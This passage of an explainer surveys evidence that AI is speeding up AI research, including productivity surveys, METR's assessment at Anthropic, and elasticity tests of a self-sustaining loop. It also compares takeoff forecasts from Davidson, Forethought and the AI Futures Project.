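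Progress therefore depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, which is anything that lets people or AI systems divide research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator, which would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The amount of useful research is limited by the researchers and equipment available or by the technology for using them together, whichever is scarcer. Trammell thinks researchers and equipment have usually been scarcer, so historical data provide little evidence about parallelisation technology.

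He distinguishes three cases for a fully automated research loop that would otherwise explode:

| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The loop explodes, as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technology they are improving | The loop still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

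In AI research, the limit has two main causes. Many computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers must also learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

AI systems may be much better than people at this kind of coordination. A new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when AI takes over research from people. AI systems also presumably won't leave to found competing companies.

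But copies of one model currently think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this in time, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain. None of these advantages makes the limit infinite, but he still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion.

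Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave up to 100 copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which included writing faster kernels and formalising a mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

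Twenty agents working independently achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain that about 100 achieved. A single team of 100 did no better, and it scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. Ten separate teams of ten did best overall, beating the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent and 100 independent agents by an average of 27 per cent across all 12 tasks.

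This is good evidence for both halves of Trammell's argument. Adding agents soon stopped helping much, but organising the same number differently helped substantially. Wang and colleagues explain the first result with a formula in which the best of *N* independent attempts is about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average. Going from 100 attempts to a million raises the best result by only a little over two standard deviations.

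Other experiments with teams of agents found that organisation matters. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team was never the best. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks but not on the one closest to AI research, which was to improve the training of a small language model. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote kernels that ran in 1 to 34 per cent less time than those from agents that only shared experience.

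These experiments put many agents on one problem, whereas an AI laboratory has thousands of open questions and can assign different agents to each, so the low returns to extra agents in the tests don't mean that a laboratory could use only a hundred. But they suggest that millions of copies would speed up any single line of research far less than their number implies. If a breakthrough needs ten experiments, each depending on the last, the laboratory can try variations at every step but still has to wait for all ten.

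### What ends the steep stretch

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, each round gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

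In this sequence, progress stops accelerating before it ends, and Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. But he doesn't treat this sequence as the likely outcome, and said in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

The level at which an intelligence explosion stops depends on what limits it. The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Lower ceilings come from the physical resources available, the best possible silicon chips, or the best possible neural networks. Progress could also stop well below all of these because the training data lack information that people rarely write down, or because the system has become too complicated to improve. Ord therefore warns against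 assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level, or with a perfectly rational mind.

A distant ceiling would have little effect until late in the takeoff. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the relative growth rate is proportional to 1 − *A*/*M*, where *A* is capability and *M* is the ceiling. The rate is still about 90 per cent of its original value when capability reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and about half when capability reaches half the ceiling. If capability initially doubled every two weeks, the rate would stay above 90 per cent of its original value for about eight months with a ceiling a million times the starting level, and for about seven weeks with a ceiling a hundred times the starting level.

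## How much AI speeds up AI research now

The feedback loop becomes strong only when AI does a large share of AI research. By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on AI's share of the work. Some figures count code, others count completed research tasks, and a few measure how fast the models improve. Code output has grown the most, but only faster improvement in the models is direct evidence of faster progress.

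### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed figures on code. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 AI wrote more than 80 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

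Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they aren't worth four years of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

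Writing code is also only part of the job. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking the results. If writing became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. Code output could not double if every line still needed as much human thought as before. An eightfold rise in output therefore means that each line now gets much less human thought, either because AI does some of the thinking or because the line matters less, and we can't tell which from line counts alone.

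Faster coding also moves the delay to other work. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Staff have far more project ideas than they can pursue.

### What staff report and what trials find

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have with no AI. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times (Cunningham et al.). By November some Anthropic staff were informally reporting gains of about 12 times from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

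People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The AI tools in that trial are now badly out of date. When METR tried to repeat it, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

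The recent evidence is therefore mostly opinion, and the upward trend in these reports is more credible than any of the numbers. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

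### Research tasks that AI completes

Chan and colleagues report, using Anthropic's data, that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If that 26 per cent took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, if AI took over the easiest work first. The share's growth, doubling about once a month, is more striking than its level.

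OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company. Its September 2026 report on research acceleration shows a record number of experiments per researcher, but this is harder to interpret because the company's compute supply was also growing.

AI's results are most impressive on work that a computer can score. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which the model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

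Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

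These were moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 others, when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers chose badly half the time, a model that won 64 per cent of the time after bad choices and 20 per cent after good ones would win 42 per cent overall. Letting it make every decision would then make research worse, though it could still be useful as a second opinion.

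### Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best measurement so far of progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

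The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The year therefore contained roughly two years of progress at the old rate. The old rate was already fast, because it followed the acceleration that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90 per cent.

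The result also depends on when the faster period is taken to start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares estimates that Anthropic had published in the spring using two different starting points. If the period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four, but this estimate uses only about two months of data from the faster period.

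METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic thought this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

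Anthropic's public estimate was a little lower. In an August 2026 document, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company acknowledged in a private version of the document that the speedup might already exceed a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

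The acceleration is more certain than how much of it comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below 50 per cent. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments (as distinct from training). Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples labour, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples experiment compute, progress is four times as fast, and the extra compute accounts for nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

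Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for a takeoff based on software alone, because such a takeoff has to work with a fixed stock of chips. An account of 2026 could fairly attribute the whole gain to AI, on the grounds that AI caused the company to buy the chips.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must much more than double the speed of researchers. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 30 × 30 = 900-fold a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 180-fold, so software progress has to be 2.9 times as fast.

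Cotra gets a similar range of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. Software progress needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute follows its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that labour now has to speed up about ten times.

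Cotra finds it reassuring that this is close to the 12-fold gain staff report. The match is weak support, though, because the estimate could easily be half or twice as large and staff may be overestimating their gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up of about 5 times. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain the company was observing.

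The gap between 5 and 40 comes largely from the dispute over experiment compute. If labour has a weight of only one-third, as Ho and Whitfill inferred from company spending, a 2.9-fold increase in software progress takes about 24 times the labour. But nobody reports a gain of 24 or 40 times. If METR is right that AI caused most of the doubling, either chips limit research less than those estimates imply or Anthropic's researchers also had more chips.

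### What agents can't yet reach

Anthropic reports that its models can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still lag far behind them in choosing goals. It thinks people are better at deciding which problems matter, which results to believe and when to abandon an approach.

AI models are also weak at debugging. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues report low success rates for earlier models. However, models usually beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem.

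AI agents can beat human researchers when they can measure each attempt, try many methods and keep what works. In an example Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a known performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, with $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

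Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how agents can improve on the best human work without being able to replace the humans. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

λ*e*^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*_H*x*_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are how fast each finds apples for a given amount of money. The table shows an invented case in which agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as humans.

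| Amount spent | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 74% | 43% |
| 10 | 37% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 40% |

AI agents make progress much faster than human professionals at first, but then stop improving. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, although a later passage of the same note says about a month. Running the agent twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth, because the first run has already found the easiest improvements.

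In the NanoGPT speedrun, one human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21 per cent, and other developers have since used the method in much larger models. Two improvements from AI systems used standard programming tricks and cut the training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

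If the model is right, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, after which research returns to the human rate. A laboratory that gets a better model every few months could have repeated bursts, and its yearly progress might double even though no agent could run the research alone. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth partly because the bursts would follow one another. The bursts would turn into an explosion only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon led to more than one doubling in the next generation.

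Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The estimate of a week is probably out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

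### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Anthropic's staff and chips were growing while its progress doubled, so the doubling doesn't show that AI could keep the acceleration going by itself. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. It requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1:

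(returns to research effort) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

They estimate the returns to research effort by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the estimate is 1. They use the slope of 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm for the effect of efficiency on capability. The remaining elasticity, the effect of capability on research effort, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

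The actual effect seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the staff poll suggests, each point added about 9 per cent (ln(4)/16). The product of the three elasticities is then just under 0.6.

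Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.7 (one unit of the natural logarithm). Capability then rises by 6.5 points, and research effort grows by a factor of about 1.8. With returns of 1, that supports a further improvement in efficiency of only 1.8 times. The next trip around the loop yields a smaller improvement still, and the acceleration fades.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and human labour is only part of research effort, so the true average may be below 9 per cent. But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate, and the other values stay the same, the returns to research effort rise to 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the product rises to about 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated from their formula.

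But the other values probably wouldn't stay the same. If software improves faster, it explains more of the index's rise, so each unit of effective compute must add fewer points. If the index gains 14 points a year and training compute grows fivefold, the fitted slope is about 5.2 with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency and about 3.6 with tenfold growth. The corresponding products are about 0.45 and 0.65. Faster software progress still strengthens the loop, but on these numbers not enough to pass the threshold.

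A bigger uncertainty is that an average over 16 points can fail to show a recent rise in the gain per point. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but the current gain would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Claude's improvement at choosing next steps and the 100-fold growth in the share of research compute that OpenAI uses for coding agents.

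Staff reports don't clearly confirm the rise. The gain they describe tripled, from fourfold in March 2026 to 12-fold in November. If Anthropic's index rose by about 18 points in that time, as its recent trend implies, each point added about 6 per cent to the gain. But the comparison is between a formal poll and informal remarks, so it can't rule out a rise either.

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. A laboratory could measure the most uncertain elasticity by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to others, then comparing how much each team gets done. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such a trial because existing studies compare working with AI to working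 without it, and so can't isolate the effect of one more point of capability.

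## What the full models forecast

To forecast what happens as AI takes over more of the research, modellers combine growth in compute, automation, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and the supply of chips in a single model. Nearly every input is uncertain, so they give each one a range. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the resulting path, and repeats this many times. If 30 per cent of these runs reach superintelligence within a year, the estimated chance of that outcome is 30 per cent. The percentage depends on the modellers' judgement in choosing the ranges.

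### From 20 to 100 per cent of tasks

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. A task counted if AI could readily do it, whether or not companies were using AI for it. His best guess was that the more capable system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his model's median time between the two points was three years.

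The length of the takeoff depends largely on the size of the gap, which Davidson put at anywhere from tenfold to a billionfold. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected the compute behind the largest models to grow about tenfold a year for some time. At that pace, a tenfold gap takes one year to cross, a 10,000-fold gap takes four and a billionfold gap takes nine. Feedback shortens the crossing, because impressive AI attracts investment and AI also helps with the research. At today's growth rates, a 10,000-fold increase would take 2.4 to 3.7 years even without feedback.

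Davidson had no direct way to measure the gap in compute between AI that can do a fifth of all work and AI that can do all of it. The difference in brain size between more and less able people corresponds to less than a factor of ten in compute, which suggests a narrow gap if less able people can do a fifth of all jobs. But GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, and the improvement between them looked smaller than the step from a fifth of all work to all of it, which suggests a wider gap.

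Most of the rapid capability gain in Davidson's model comes after the gap, once AI can do all cognitive tasks. His worked example starts with 20,000 researchers who double the quality of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumes that ideas will be a hundred times harder to find by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, so the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. But a company that had just trained such a system would have enough chips to run about 100 million copies of it, which would finish the work within about a month. Davidson expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after AI reached this level.

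The full model has 16 main parameters and about fifty others. Astral Codex Ten tried changing them and found that the dates shifted easily but the burst of progress was harder to remove. The burst disappeared if extra researchers working in parallel added very little, or if the tasks AI couldn't do delayed everything else. The "conservative" preset also removed it, even after the blogger reset those two settings to normal.

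Davidson guessed that investors would start taking AI seriously around 2034, and the model put human-level AI in the early 2040s. Those dates are now outdated. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer figures bring the model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The estimate of the gap hasn't been tested in the same way, because nobody has measured what share of cognitive tasks AI could do today.

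### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts on the day AI takes over all AI research, which is where the earlier model was weakest. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, giving the laboratory 900 times as much research labour. From then on, the supply of chips stays fixed and four parameters determine what happens.

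| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement in software before it reaches its limits | A factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | About 10¹⁰ |
| Returns to parallel labour, *p* | Less important to the result | About 0.3 |

The last two medians are calculated from the other figures. The 10¹⁰ is the middle of the range on the scale the model uses, and 0.3 is the value of *p* at which 900 times the labour gives roughly eight times the speed. The *r* in this model already accounts for the chips that experiments need.

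Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. With the median values, each doubling is only about 3 per cent shorter than the last. At the top of the range for *r* doublings get 14 per cent shorter, and at the bottom 37 per cent longer. The model also lowers *r* by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software can't improve any further. Starting from 1.2, *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to that limit, which is between three and nine, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the one before.

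In the median case, the loop barely accelerates, and most of the gain comes from the eightfold jump in speed at the start. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. With compute frozen, eight times the software progress is four times the overall progress, so even without further acceleration a laboratory would make four years of progress in one year.

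| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. Making that much progress in four months, starting from systems that already match the best human researchers, would be a hard takeoff. Ten years of progress in one year is less likely because it requires both high returns and distant limits. Forethought thinks thirty years of progress in one year won't happen without a major change in how AI works.

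The result depends most on the initial speed-up, which is estimated largely by asking researchers. Five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would go with the 900-fold workforce, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. The average was about 5, which implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When the same people estimated each source of the gain separately, the average rose to 14. In another survey, researchers said a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down by 40 per cent, from which AI 2027's forecasters calculated a 21-fold speed-up. An eightfold median is a cautious reading of these answers, but the researchers asked about a 900-fold workforce have never experienced anything close to it.

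Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. Some of its simplifications, such as the fixed supply of chips, make takeoff too slow. Others make it too fast, since the model includes no pauses to check that new systems are safe and lets labour replace chips fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model the feedback more broadly, across software, hardware and the rest of the economy. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In this kind of growth, most of the change comes at the end. On the simplest hyperbolic path that becomes infinite after six years, the first tenfold increase takes 5.4 years and the next takes about six and a half months.

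### Acceleration through research taste alone

The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 used a different method. It listed milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next, and divided that time by how much AI would speed them up along the way. For example, if a step would take people ten years, and AI's speed-up rises steadily from 5 times to 25 times during the step, it takes about one year. The result depends mostly on the estimates of human time, which are also the hardest to check because no human team has ever taken these steps.

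The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025. It models a laboratory's progress in three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human researchers. At the end of the second stage, a company would lose nothing by dismissing its human researchers. Software, training compute and the supply of chips for experiments all change together in the model.

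Once AI writes all the code, further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments. The forecasters ask whether the loop would speed up through taste alone, with no extra compute and no further gains in coding. The answer depends on *m*, the number of times research taste doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, and on β from the growth equation. When efficiency doubles, better taste multiplies the pace of research by 2^*m*, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The loop accelerates if *m* is larger than β.

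In AI 2027's model, each doubling of research speed took about 70 per cent as long as the one before, whereas in the median case of the new model each takes 20 per cent longer. In terms of the two rates, *m* was about twice β in the old model and is about 0.8 times β in the new one, mostly because the estimate of how fast taste improves is lower. The uncertainty is large, though, with doublings getting faster in 38 per cent of all runs, and at least as quickly as in AI 2027 in 17 per cent.

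A loop that fails this test can still produce a takeoff, because the laboratory in the model keeps buying chips and coding still contributes a little. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, ran it with his own settings. AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence within one year in 26 per cent of runs and within three years in 43 per cent. He then raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could matter a lot within three years. It also leaves out the possibility that laboratories will switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

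In the model, early takeoffs tend to be fast, partly because of taste. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 per cent have a taste loop stronger than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all runs. The developers built in some of this link by assuming that coding and taste improve quickly or slowly together.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, trusts the model more on when takeoff starts than on how fast it goes. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better evidence about any one parameter. That seems right, because when the AI 2027 forecasters changed their framework, their median feedback loop went from accelerating to fading without any new experiment on research taste.

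### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, and most of the revisions changed when takeoff starts rather than how long it lasts. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65 per cent of the pace described in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had put the whole takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

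By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were growing faster than either had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80 per cent reliability time horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one. His takeoff forecast became only slightly faster.

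Relying on time horizons was a serious weakness. METR had pointed out in February that changing a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August update therefore gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed of about 20 times normal. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028. Separate extrapolations of company revenue and of time horizons gave similar dates, which somewhat reassured the AI Futures Project.

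Two other changes in August affected takeoff itself, in opposite directions. The model began simulating the leading AI system's training run, so software improvements no longer take effect at once, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, also showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI taste improves and how much the best researchers' taste is worth.

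The effect of that change on the taste-only loop can be worked out roughly, if β and everything else stay at Lifland's December values:

| Forecaster | How fast AI taste improves (the model's slope) | Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | About 6% longer |
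| Brendan Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | About 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | About 11% shorter |

Three people who built or maintain the same model have estimates on both sides of the threshold, and their estimates of the slope differ by less than current tests of taste can detect. Halstead also distrusts the fastest results because real research has more sequential steps than any formula includes. He gives a 25 per cent chance that takeoff must take at least six months.

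*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how to slow AI development, which can also be used to estimate how progress might be spread over an 18-month takeoff. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, it takes 1.5 years to go from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. If quadrupling research compute also doubles research speed, as in one of Gan's examples, the first quarter of the progress takes 11 months, the second four, the third two and the last one. Progress is continuous, but half of it falls in the last three months. The exact split depends on how Gan measures capability, which is simply on a scale from 0 to 1.

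### The forecast moves into 2027

The largest revision came in November, in response to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In the AI 2027 scenario, that speed-up came five months later. In August the project had still judged progress to be at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

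All of the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace every human researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. So they think the step from automating research to automating all white-collar work could well take less than a year.

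Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI completes at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
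| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods draw on the same few months of data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The last method is also fragile, because it forecasts only from the matching runs, which are a small and unusual set. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

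The model gave this observation such a low probability that the model may be wrong, in which case its surviving runs aren't a good guide either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is near 1.3, most of the reason for the revision disappears.

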